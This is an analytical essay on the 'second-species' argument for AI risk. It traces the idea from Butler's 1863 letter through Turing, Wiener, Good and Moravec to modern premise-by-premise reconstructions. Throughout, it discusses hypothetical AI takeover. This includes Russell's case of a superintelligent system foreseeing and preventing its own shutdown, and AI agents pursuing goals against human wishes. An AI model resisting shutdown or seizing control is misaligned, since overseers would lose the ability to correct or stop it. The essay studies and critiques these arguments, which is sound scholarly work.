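# The second-species argument for AI risk and the premises it needs

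## What the second-species argument says

The second-species argument is one of the main arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity as a whole. According to the argument, humans control the Earth because they are more intelligent than other animals. If people build machines more intelligent than themselves, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on the planet and lose control of its future, as gorillas lost control of theirs to humans. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the argument in 2020, but the worry is much older. The English writer Samuel Butler described machines as humanity's successors in 1863.

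### The gorilla comparison

The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the best-known version of the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have essentially no future except the one that humans choose to let them have. Russell supposes that they would have a very unfavourable opinion of this outcome if they could give one. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are.

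The philosopher Nick Bostrom had also used the example of gorillas five years earlier, in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. He added that humans have an advantage the gorillas lacked, because humans get to build the machine. A review of the book in The Economist described the arrival of "a second intelligent species", which is close to the name Ngo later chose.

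People reduced gorilla numbers without setting out to, by clearing forests, hunting for meat and spreading disease, so the comparison doesn't require the stronger species to be malicious. Gorillas still exist, but they have lost any say in what happens to them. Taken strictly, the comparison therefore points towards humans losing control, and the claim that humans would go extinct needs further support.

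### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Whether it already exists is disputed. OpenAI says that the AGI era has begun, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* discusses whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model has shown general intelligence. Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition includes groups because a hundred thousand copies of a program, working together at high speed, might outdo any human organisation even if one copy were no cleverer than a good engineer.

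The argument concerns what the literature calls goal-directed agents, which are systems whose behaviour is well explained by their choosing actions for their expected effect on some outcome. Unlike a pocket calculator, a chess program is a goal-directed agent, at least when playing chess, because the best way to predict its next move is to work out which move most improves its chance of winning. The definition does not require consciousness or feeling.

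Such an agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what the relevant humans want. Misalignment differs from incompetence, such as misunderstanding an order and spoiling the job, because a misaligned system may understand perfectly well what people want and still pursue something else. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell traces the danger to the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective. Designers cannot write down everything they care about, and the machine pursues what they did write down. Deciding which humans are relevant is a further difficulty, since a system that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator and hardly anyone else.

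Finally, the argument concerns two possible outcomes, disempowerment and existential catastrophe. Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the ability to determine its long-run future, whether or not anyone dies. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of the value that humanity's future could have had. Disempowerment is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. For example, if humans lived on in comfort under the care of machines, they would have lost their power, but whether this was an existential catastrophe would depend on what makes a future valuable.

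### Capability, power and control

Russell describes the problem of control as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". This would be a contradiction if "power" meant the same thing both times, so capability, power and control need separate definitions. Capability is the range of tasks a system would perform well if it tried. Power is what it can bring about when others resist. Control belongs to whoever determines the outcome.

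A system can be very capable and have very little power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, was superhuman at Go but could do nothing to anyone away from the board. Power can also exist without much capability, as when a child inherits a throne and adults obey. Power is also different from control. If two armies are each strong enough to wreck the other's plans, both have power, but neither controls how the war ends.

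The second-species argument moves from a claim about capability, that machines will be more intelligent than people, to a claim about control, that people will no longer determine their future. This takes two steps, from capability to power and from power to control, and each can fail. A very capable system might lack the access, resources or inclination to turn its abilities into power, and a powerful one might still face humans who can overrule it. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, raised the possibility of keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he had little faith in it. He was imagining people who keep power over a machine more capable than they are. Russell thinks this would not work because a superintelligent system would foresee the move and prevent it, since it cannot achieve its objective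 once it is off. His reply depends on assumptions about the system's goals as well as its intelligence.

Capability is not one quantity, which also complicates the argument's starting point. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, concluded from this that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Russell answers with chimpanzees, which probably beat people at some tests of short-term memory, such as recalling sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because humans allow it. Some psychologists dispute the memory result, but any ability in which an animal surpasses people would support Russell's point. His reply succeeds against the claim that comparison is meaningless. It also narrows what a defender of the argument has to show, from superior intelligence overall to superiority at the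 particular tasks by which humans gained their position and keep it. Identifying those tasks is a question about human history, and the answer is less obvious than it looks.

### Analogy and deduction

Russell and Bostrom present the gorilla story as an argument by analogy. In such an argument, two cases share one feature and the first also has a second feature, so the other probably has it too. Gorillas share the planet with something more intelligent and have lost control of their future. Humans may soon share the planet with something more intelligent, so they may lose control of their future too.

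An analogy never guarantees its conclusion, and its strength depends mostly on whether the shared feature produced the outcome in the first case. The comparison with gorillas has some force if humans came to dominate them because of superior intelligence, but much less if the cause was something that merely accompanied intelligence. Differences between the cases also matter, and Bostrom's remark about who builds the machine points to a large one, since gorillas had no hand in choosing what humans would want. Finally, only one species has ever come to dominate the whole planet, and a single case is weak support for a general rule.

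A deduction works differently. It sets out premises from which the conclusion is supposed to follow with certainty. Philosophers call a deductive argument valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. They call it sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Here is a crude deductive version of the second-species argument:

1. Whichever agents on Earth are the most capable control the Earth's future.
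2. AI agents will become the most capable agents on Earth.
3. If AI agents control the Earth's future, humans do not.
4. Therefore humans will not control the Earth's future.

This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. It would be invalid if the first premise were only that humans control the Earth because they are the most capable agents on it now. Machines could then surpass humans in intelligence without humans losing control, for instance if the machines had no goals that conflicted with human wishes. The prediction requires a general law rather than an explanation of one past event, and people who use the gorilla story tend to move from the explanation to the law without noticing.

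Validity also requires "capable" to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If it means "good at gaining and holding control over the world", the first premise is close to true by definition, but the second becomes a very bold forecast that no result in mathematics or programming can establish. If it means "good at cognitive tasks", the second premise looks plausible given the pace of AI progress, but the first becomes a substantial claim about how the world works. A reader who accepts each premise in its most believable sense is using two different meanings of "capable", so the argument is no longer valid.

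Soundness is a demanding standard for arguments about the future, since nobody can yet know that their premises are true. A valid argument is still useful when its premises are only probable, because the chance that its conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false. If three premises are each 90 per cent likely, the conclusion is at least 70 per cent likely, but if each is only 60 per cent likely, the chances of falsehood add up to 120 per cent and the rule sets no minimum. The claim that humans *could* lose control needs far less support than the claim that they *will*, but it leaves open how worried anyone should be. This is one reason why Ngo's version, which has four premises, argues for a significant chance of disaster in the absence of a concerted effort to prevent it.

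### The argument in 2026

The comparison with another species is now common in public debate. In September 2026 Josh Engels told the BBC that in some ways it is better to think of AI as a second species that people are practically giving birth to than as a technology. Engels had recently left the AGI safety team at Google DeepMind for METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In the Russian text of the interview, Лаврентьева (2026), *ИИ может стать новым видом, который человек не сможет контролировать*, Engels says that such a species might have values radically unlike human ones, and sees many ways it could gradually strip humanity of its influence and its ability to decide its own future. *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Engels also warned of "immense harm" within five years. The loss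 Engels describes is gradual, and neither the gorilla story nor the deductive version above requires a sudden seizure of power.

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark takes the word "species" more literally. In an October interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, which InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026) summarises in Ukrainian, Tegmark defined a species as an entity that can preserve its own complexity and copy itself. Software can already copy itself, and Tegmark expects that sufficiently able robots could clear land, build factories and manufacture more robots. This definition is too broad, since it arguably includes computer worms, which nobody expects to take control from humans. Tegmark's account of how a conflict might start is more useful. People keep horses because they find them useful or like them, but destroy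 ants that get in the way. Suppose machines that run the planet decide to cover California with data centres. The residents resist the demolition of their houses, and the machines come to treat them as an obstacle. The example doesn't require the machines to want to kill anyone, but it does assume that they already have control and that their goals leave out the residents' interests. It therefore illustrates what might follow a loss of control but gives little reason to expect one.

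Elon Musk, whose own company builds AI models, makes the argument by comparing humans to chimpanzees. On *The Builders*, an interview programme presented by the biographer Walter Isaacson, he said it was hard to imagine humans staying in control if the total of digital intelligence reached a million times that of biological intelligence. People could not expect something so far beyond them to obey, just as chimpanzees cannot give orders to people. The interview was recorded in August and broadcast on 20 October, according to the Chinese account in 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). In July, Musk had predicted in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans would no longer be in control in ten.

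This version differs from others because Musk then added that a superior AI may have little interest in ruling humans, just as people do not usually concern themselves with the affairs of chimpanzees in the forest. Another Chinese version of the interview, in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), has the chimpanzees in a nature reserve, with humans watching from a distance. In IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a similar but bleaker outcome in which humanity survives as a protected curiosity.

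Musk's addition does not alter the argument's claim that humans would lose control. Humans decide whether chimpanzees have a reserve and where its boundaries are. Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people who had no interest in ruling them wanted their land or their meat. The addition does change what life would probably be like after humans lost control, and so whether the word "catastrophe" fits. Musk hopes that a curious and truth-seeking AI would find humanity worth preserving, but that is a claim about the AI's goals and would need its own defence.

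Critics reply that companies use apocalyptic talk to lobby for strict rules that would hold back cheaper open models, as InternetUA also notes. That may be a good reason to give less weight to claims from people with a company to protect, but it doesn't affect whether the premises are true.

### Questions the argument raises

Butler and later writers expected machines to succeed humanity, and some of them welcomed the prospect. One historical question is what changed when this expectation became a warning. Another question is what the short versions of the argument leave out, and whether Ngo's four premises supply it.

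The premises raise factual questions. Did humans gain control over other species through intelligence, or mostly through culture, numbers and cooperation? Does the argument require AI systems to have goals of their own, and why would those goals conflict with human ones? How could greater capability lead to control, when less capable people often direct more capable ones? How closely does a system that people have trained, tested and sold resemble a rival that evolved on its own?

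Other questions concern the conclusion. It is not clear that humanity, divided as it is, controls its future even now, or that losing such control to a benign AI would be a catastrophe. Writers also disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Russell complains that sceptics have never explained why superintelligent machines would stay under human control, which seems to assume that we should expect danger until someone shows otherwise. Other writers prefer to estimate the probability of each step towards disaster and multiply these estimates together. The two approaches can lead to very different levels of alarm.

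## Machine succession from Samuel Butler to Hans Moravec

Machine succession is the idea that machines will replace humans as the leading form of life or mind on Earth. The writers who developed it disagreed about how this would happen and whether to object to it. Some expected machines to crowd people out without intending to. Others pictured a machine that pursues a purpose and outwits the people who obstruct it.

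### Butler's evolving machines

Samuel Butler read Charles Darwin's newly published *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand. In June 1863, under the name Cellarius, he applied Darwin's reasoning to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Plants and animals change because the better-adapted ones leave more descendants. Butler thought machines change because people keep the most useful designs, copy them with small improvements and drop the others. He wrote that the pocket watch had descended in this way from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct. He also thought machines were developing far faster than animals ever had. People kept giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to become for machines what intellect had been for humans, eventually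 making humans the inferior race.

Butler's letter describes humanity's successors as perpetually calm, free of ambition and regret. They rise because people depend on them, not because they want to rule. Butler observed that every day more people were tending machines or spending their lives improving them. Machines also need people to fuel them, repair them and, above all, build them, so he concluded that they would treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs. He thought humans would probably be better off domesticated than wild. This protection would last only while machines could not reproduce without human help, and Butler pointed out that machinery was already making machinery.

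Butler ends his letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He adds that if people find this impossible, it proves their servitude has already begun. But people can depend on something without being governed by it, as a city depends on its water supply. Dependence gives power to someone else only if there is someone else to use it. The letter does contain the basis for a better argument. If nobody can halt or redirect the development of machinery because everybody needs the next improvement, then people have lost control of it, even though nobody else has gained control.

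Butler rewrote the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country whose people once destroyed all the machines invented in the previous 271 years. Their reasons fill three chapters called "The Book of the Machines", most of which Butler presents as a treatise by a local professor. To the objection that machines cannot breed, the professor replies that red clover cannot breed without bees, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, quotes the question Butler used to press the point: how few machines have not been systematically produced by other machines? The professor also explains why people help machines develop. They gain by improving machines and suffer if they make do with inferior ones. This pressure comes from rivalry among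 humans, and it is the part of Butler's case that has held up best.

### Whether Butler meant it

In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called the theory in the machine chapters of *Erewhon* "obviously absurd" and claimed to have begun it "for mere fun". He explained that he wanted to show how a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, had defended Christianity by comparing its doctrines with the workings of nature. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler offered the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

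There is some reason to discount this, since reviewers had taken the chapters for mockery of Darwin and Butler was writing to reassure a man he admired. But he had also argued the other side. In *Lucubratio Ebria*, a piece for The Press in July 1865, he corrected "a previous correspondent", in fact himself, for treating machines as creatures that would triumph over mankind. He now regarded them as extra limbs, describing an umbrella as an organ for keeping dry and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. A second treatise in *Erewhon* defends this view against the professor's. In 1901 Butler recalled that an early article treating machines "from a different point of view" had led him to a theory he believed "quite sound", and he never said that of the succession argument. Although the two treatises reach different conclusions, Critical Posthumanism, an online reference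 work, notes that even the anti-machine author holds that machines have made man what he is.

Butler probably enjoyed the theory and thought it fallacious. His doubt doesn't refute it, but he was right about its weak point. The professor infers that because machines, like living things, change through selection, they will also treat their rivals as living things do. If machines are limbs, the inference fails, because limbs have no interests apart from their owner's. Anyone who argues for succession therefore needs to explain how machines come to have interests of their own.

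A successor can be separate from humanity without being conscious. The narrator of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), which *Babbage Meets Darwin* also covers, imagines the planet passing to machines as intricate as human language, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Butler imagined serene successors, but Eliot's Earth has nobody left for whom things can go well or badly.

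### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing reached Butler's conclusion by a different argument. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a lecture given in Manchester around 1951, he described a machine that would learn from experience under a schoolmaster, who could signal pleasure or pain to it. Once such machines had started to think, he said, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI risk, lists the lecture as an early account of a rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover.

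Turing never said why a machine that could outthink people would take control of them. He went from capability to control with only the word "therefore", and he mentioned no goal that control would serve. He did not sound especially frightened either. He predicted that intellectuals would oppose the project for fear of losing their jobs, and that they would be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He was more sober in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, his BBC talk of May 1951, where he compared the danger to that of the pig or the rat superseding humanity. People don't worry about pigs and rats, he said, because they have lived beside them for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, but by this he meant that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next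 thousand years.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, supplied much of what Turing had left out. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) defended Butler's prediction against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that kept a record of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as mobility and command of the pieces. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener warned that people might understand such a machine only when it was too late to act, as a driver may see a wall too late to stop.

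In Wiener's examples, people give the machine its purpose. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt because the factory makes six months' worth of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production. A machine that has learned nuclear strategy from war games wins on points but sacrifices the nation's survival, which the rules of the game did not count. Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A machine can cause such harm by effectively pursuing an objective that leaves something out, even if it does not want power or rebel.

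Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. A master wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supposed that clever Greek philosophers held as slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. This comparison is weaker than the bottle factory example because, unlike that example, it assumes that the machine has wishes of its own. The philosophers had such wishes before they were enslaved, and their intelligence only helped them act on them.

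The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, reasoned in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and he expected an "explosion" to follow. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, so it was important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In his better-known 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine would surpass humans at that too, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it.

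People who quote Good's 1965 passage often leave out its condition that the machine tell us how to keep it under control, as the film-maker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The condition is odd because a machine that can be relied on to give honest advice about its own control is already largely under control. Good began the paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but by 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

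### Moravec's children of the mind

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected the same outcome and looked forward to it. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial offspring have displaced it. He expected these offspring to grow up, seek their fortunes in the wider universe and remember their human parents, who would fade away.

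Moravec based his dates on computing power. After years of programming robots to see, he judged that matching the work of the human retina would take about a billion calculations a second. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gave him roughly ten trillion. He projected from past trends that a supercomputer would reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. In *Robot* (1999) he raised the figure tenfold and put robots with human-level reasoning at around 2040. Supercomputers passed his original mark in the early 2000s, but none of them could think like a person, so speed alone was not enough. The exact date matters little to the succession argument, because Moravec needed only the claim that machines would eventually do everything people do, and do it more cheaply.

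His account of why machines would then replace people starts with the origin of life. The Glasgow chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had proposed that the first things to reproduce on Earth were clay crystals. Carbon-based molecules began as useful accessories to the crystals, became better at carrying information, and eventually replaced them without any conflict, because the molecules could reproduce on their own. Cairns-Smith called this a genetic takeover, and Moravec thought another was under way. Human genes had built brains that could learn from other brains, so people now pass on a growing share of their inheritance, from language to engineering, outside their genes. Machines already carry some of this inheritance. When they can carry all of it, including the knowledge of how to make more machines, it can continue without human bodies. The clay hypothesis remains speculative, but Moravec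 used it mainly as an illustration.

Moravec then argued that intelligent machines, however benevolent, threaten human existence because they are "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". A machine no cleverer than a person would still cost less to produce and maintain, and could work without rest. A country that gave up such machines would fall behind its military enemies or its trading partners. The professor in *Erewhon* had made much the same argument about people who use inferior machines. If all of humanity agreed to give them up, Moravec thought, some plague or asteroid would eventually destroy it anyway.

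Later readers most often quote a passage from *Robot* in which Moravec wrote that "biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." He gave the example of South America, whose mammals, which he described as marsupials, evolved apart from those of North America until the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents. Northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems then wiped out nearly all the southern ones within a few thousand years. He argued that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot companies competing with one another for matter, energy and space would push prices beyond what humans could pay, and people would starve as a side effect.

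The history is more complicated than Moravec suggested. Many of the southern mammals were not marsupials, and the large marsupial-like predators seem to have died out before their northern counterparts arrived. Armadillos and opossums moved north and still live in North America. These cases make "almost never survive" much too strong, though superior competitors may still sometimes eliminate inferior ones.

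The economic argument also has a gap. If robots make labour nearly worthless and land very expensive, people who live on wages are ruined, but people who own land or robots become rich. Humans as a group are ruined only if most of them own almost nothing and receive no support, or if human property rights are no longer upheld. Moravec saw this and proposed the comfortable retirement. Real markets are not completely free, because governments collect taxes, so a tax on robot industries could pay for pensions, and the retirement age could fall until everyone was in effect born retired. Laws built into the robot companies would keep them tame. Earth would remain a home for ordinary humans, and anyone who wished to become a superintelligence would have to leave. Beyond Earth, machines and transformed humans would compete and evolve without these restraints.

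Under this arrangement, retired humans who contribute nothing to production would have to keep governing companies far more capable than themselves. Moravec said that humanity's main job would be to secure the continued cooperation of the robot industries. He expected the retirement to be long and pleasant, but not permanent.

The prospect of machines replacing people did not trouble Moravec, because he regarded the robots as descendants. People accept that their children will outlive and replace them, and he thought they should feel the same about machines built from human knowledge. He also imagined people joining the machines, in one version through a robot surgeon that copies a brain layer by layer into a computer while the patient stays awake. Some present-day thinkers who welcome AI successors hold a similar view. But the comparison with children is hard to reconcile with the rest of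 Moravec's argument. If competition determines which machines flourish, they will keep humour, affection or curiosity only where these traits help them compete. That gives reason to think the machines would gradually lose their resemblance to people, whereas parents can usually count on their children resembling them.

### Minsky's welcome and Joy's alarm

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came closer to removing the conflict. In his 1994 *Scientific American* article "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", he answered yes, but added that the robots will be our children. He began with the limits of human bodies and brains, estimating from memory experiments that people learn about two bits of information a second, so that a hundred years of study would not fill a compact disc. He proposed that people replace worn-out or inadequate parts, including parts of the brain, with artificial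 ones that might work a million times faster. The heirs he described are altered humans at least as much as machines. The change comes from people's own wish for longer and better lives, not from defeat by a rival species. The article says little about people who decline the replacements, or about machines that were never human.

Moravec's work horrified Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for *Wired* in 2000, Joy quoted the passage about South America at length and called it a textbook dystopia. He also quoted, with some embarrassment at its source, an argument by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski expected people to drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Butler had closed with a similar argument in 1863, though his was ironic.

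Joy disagreed with Moravec about whether the successors would be humanity's children, not about the forecast itself. He thought it much more likely that a robot's existence would be unlike a human one in any way we understand, and that humanity would be lost on the way. Self-replication worried him most. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a robot that can copy itself may become many, and he feared the same of engineered organisms and molecular machines. He proposed that people give up some lines of research entirely. Moravec had already answered that whoever gives them up will lose to those who do not, and Joy replied mainly by citing examples such as the renunciation of biological weapons.

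### Replacement and defeat

These writers describe two mechanisms. In evolutionary replacement, machines spread because they do better than people at whatever the economy or the environment rewards. They need to be cheap, useful and easy to copy, but they don't need to be hostile or have goals. In defeat by an agent, a machine pursues an outcome that people stand in the way of, and it is clever enough to get past them. Butler and Moravec rely mostly on replacement. Wiener and Good supply most of the ideas behind defeat by an agent, although Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner without opposing him.

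If every machine did exactly what its owner wanted, machines could not defeat humans, but they could still replace them. Each owner might want the cheaper worker or the stronger army, and their combined choices might leave most people with neither income nor influence. An off switch helps against a machine that acts against its owner's wishes, provided the machine cannot prevent its use. It does little against replacement, because nobody who profits from a machine wants to switch it off. Only an agreement among the owners, or a government strong enough to bind them, would help. An agent that defeated humans would hold the control they had lost, whereas after a replacement perhaps nobody would.

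The modern argument took its central image from the theory of replacement and most of its reasoning from the theory of defeat. From Butler and Moravec it kept the comparison between species, the idea that the stronger species need not be malicious, and the use of competition to explain why people don't stop building the machines. It dropped Moravec's clay analogy, the claim that succession is inevitable and, usually, the pride in machines as our offspring. From Wiener it took the danger of giving a machine a badly specified purpose, which Russell made central to his own account. From Good it took the possibility that machines would improve quickly once they could design their successors. Good had also added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it, and the modern argument made meeting that condition the main problem.

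The gorilla story does not fit neatly under either heading, because humans are goal-directed agents but displaced gorillas without setting out to. Russell's explanation of why people could not switch off a superintelligent machine, by contrast, concerns an agent that foresees the attempt and prevents it. Showing that AI systems will have no goals of their own would answer that explanation but not Moravec's argument about the marketplace. Taxes and property law might hold off the market competition Moravec describes without stopping a machine that can outwit the people who enforce them. Defeat by an agent also does not depend on whether AI systems resemble evolved species closely enough for Butler's kind of selection to act on them.

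## Short versions of the argument and the premises they leave out

People usually state the modern argument in a sentence or two and don't specify whether machines would replace humans or defeat them. Writing out these short versions as numbered premises makes their assumptions easier to see.

### Carlsmith's single premise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, reduces the argument to one premise and a conclusion:

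1. AGIs would be like "a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans".
2. Therefore, "That's scary".

Carlsmith often uses this version when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. He also calls it "very far from airtight logic", and elsewhere he sets out a longer argument in six steps and gives a probability for each.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone. People already live among governments and armies far more powerful than any individual, and whether that is frightening depends on what those bodies are trying to do and what restrains them. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that sharing a planet with any more powerful species is frightening. Many people would accept this, because a danger can be frightening without being likely. A one per cent chance of a crash would keep most passengers off a plane. But we then can't infer much from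 the conclusion about how likely the danger is, since risks of one per cent and 90 per cent are both frightening.

The premise also describes AGIs as more powerful than humans, not just more intelligent, so it assumes the step from capability to power. In a footnote, Carlsmith adds a sentence for listeners with more time: if superintelligent AIs pursue goals that conflict with human interests, people won't be able to stop them. This adds a claim about control that applies only if the goals conflict, and Carlsmith doesn't say there how likely that is. Carlsmith also compares AI to aliens on their way to Earth, but concedes that the cases differ because people get to build the AIs.

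Most of the essay is about what the image of a rival species leaves out. Carlsmith describes a filmmaker who befriended an octopus, and he wishes people could approach new kinds of mind with the same gentleness and curiosity. He doesn't conclude that this would be safe, and his other example is Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaskan grizzly bears before one killed and ate him.

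### From human dominance to AI dominance

Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote a longer version for the research group AI Impacts. It appears in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published in August 2024, and has four steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive and coordination abilities.
2. Therefore any other "species" whose abilities exceed human ones will come to dominate humans in the same way.
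3. AI will in effect be such a "species".
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

The last step follows from the second and third, but the second does not follow from the first, because explaining a past event does not establish a general law. For example, a tennis player may have won all her titles because of her powerful serve and still beat a newcomer who serves harder.

The explanation of human dominance also mentions cognitive and coordination abilities, while the law mentions only superior abilities. AI systems might reason better than any individual person and still coordinate badly with one another. AI Impacts' wiki page on the argument, *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, raises the similar objection that a calculator is better at sums than any human but does not dominate people.

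Calling AI a "species" also suggests that AI systems share goals and side with one another. Belonging to the same species does not guarantee this, since humans have fought one another throughout their history.

Finally, the argument concludes that AI will dominate humans, although AI Impacts lists it as an argument for existential risk. To reach that risk, the version on the wiki page states that humans will lose control "and the future will lose most of its value". The premise about human dominance does not support the claim about lost value, which needs its own argument.

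### The control problem argument

Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, observe that defenders rarely if ever lay out the structure of their case. Karina Vold and Daniel Harris reconstruct it from several authors, chiefly Bostrom and Russell:

1. People could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
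2. If an AI system has such an advantage over human intelligence, humans may be unable to control it.
3. Therefore people could build an AI system that humans cannot control.
4. A system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals.
5. Therefore people could build an AI system that humans cannot control and whose goals conflict with human values.
6. AI systems will probably converge on certain subgoals that harm human interests.
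7. Therefore people could build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

"Decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. If it means that here, the first premise is a very strong claim and the second is true almost by definition. Vold and Harris say they use the phrase differently, and at one point describe it as ability well above the human level in some relevant domain. On that reading, the first premise is modest, and the second must connect that ability to loss of control.

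The second premise rests on Russell's gorilla problem. Vold and Harris add that more intelligent systems are hard to understand and predict. They cite AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that neither its engineers nor expert players had foreseen. This unpredictability makes accidents more likely, because people may notice a problem too late. But an unpredictable system can still be under human control, since anyone in the room could have ended AlphaGo's game without being able to predict its moves.

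The argument also moves too quickly between different kinds of possibility. If nobody knows whether a burglar could pick a new lock, we can say that it may be unpickable, but this "may" only expresses ignorance and doesn't show that an unpickable lock is possible. In the same way, the claim that humans *may* be unable to control a system doesn't establish that an uncontrollable system is possible. The independence of intelligence and goals means only that a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal without contradiction. It doesn't settle whether engineers would ever produce such a system.

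The final inference leaves out the scale of the harm. An agent that pursues a subgoal such as acquiring resources could harm human interests without threatening human existence, as many companies do. The conclusion follows only if the harm is large enough to threaten human existence and people fail to stop it.

Vold and Harris conclude only that the danger is possible. They call it a "(very) low probability risk" and expect any extinction to come indirectly, through the loss of what people need to survive. The low probability is their own judgement. It does not follow from the premises, and they say at the outset that they do not aim to assign probabilities. One of their examples, borrowed from Russell, fits poorly with the claim that extinction would come indirectly. In it, a machine reverses the acidification of the oceans with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in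 the air. The loss of oxygen would reach everyone on Earth, which is their own test for a direct risk.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon find a different fault in the standard argument, which they reduce to two premises: AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. Olle Häggström (2021), a Swedish mathematician, replies that the argument survives a careful analysis of its concepts. A defender can avoid the ambiguity by using "intelligence" throughout to mean skill at finding means to ends, because escaping control is a matter of finding means to an end. The defender must then show that AI systems will have this skill in dealing with people and institutions, not just in games or mathematics.

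### A completed version

All three versions leave out some of the same steps. They don't establish that whatever gave humans control over other species would also give AI control over humans. They don't explain why many AI systems would act as a group, or why a single one would be enough. They say too little about whether AI systems would use their abilities against human wishes, and about why domination would be a catastrophe. Adding these steps gives the following argument:

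1. Humans control other species because humans are far better at certain tasks, such as planning, inventing and cooperating.
2. If that is why humans control other species, then humans will lose control of their future to any agents that are far better than humans at those tasks, act as one, and use their ability against human wishes.
3. Some AI agents will become far better than humans at those tasks.
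4. Those AI agents will act as one, either because there is only one or because they form a group that humans cannot divide.
5. Those AI agents will use their ability against human wishes.
6. If humans lose control of their future to AI agents that act against human wishes, the result will be an existential catastrophe.
7. Therefore there will be an existential catastrophe.

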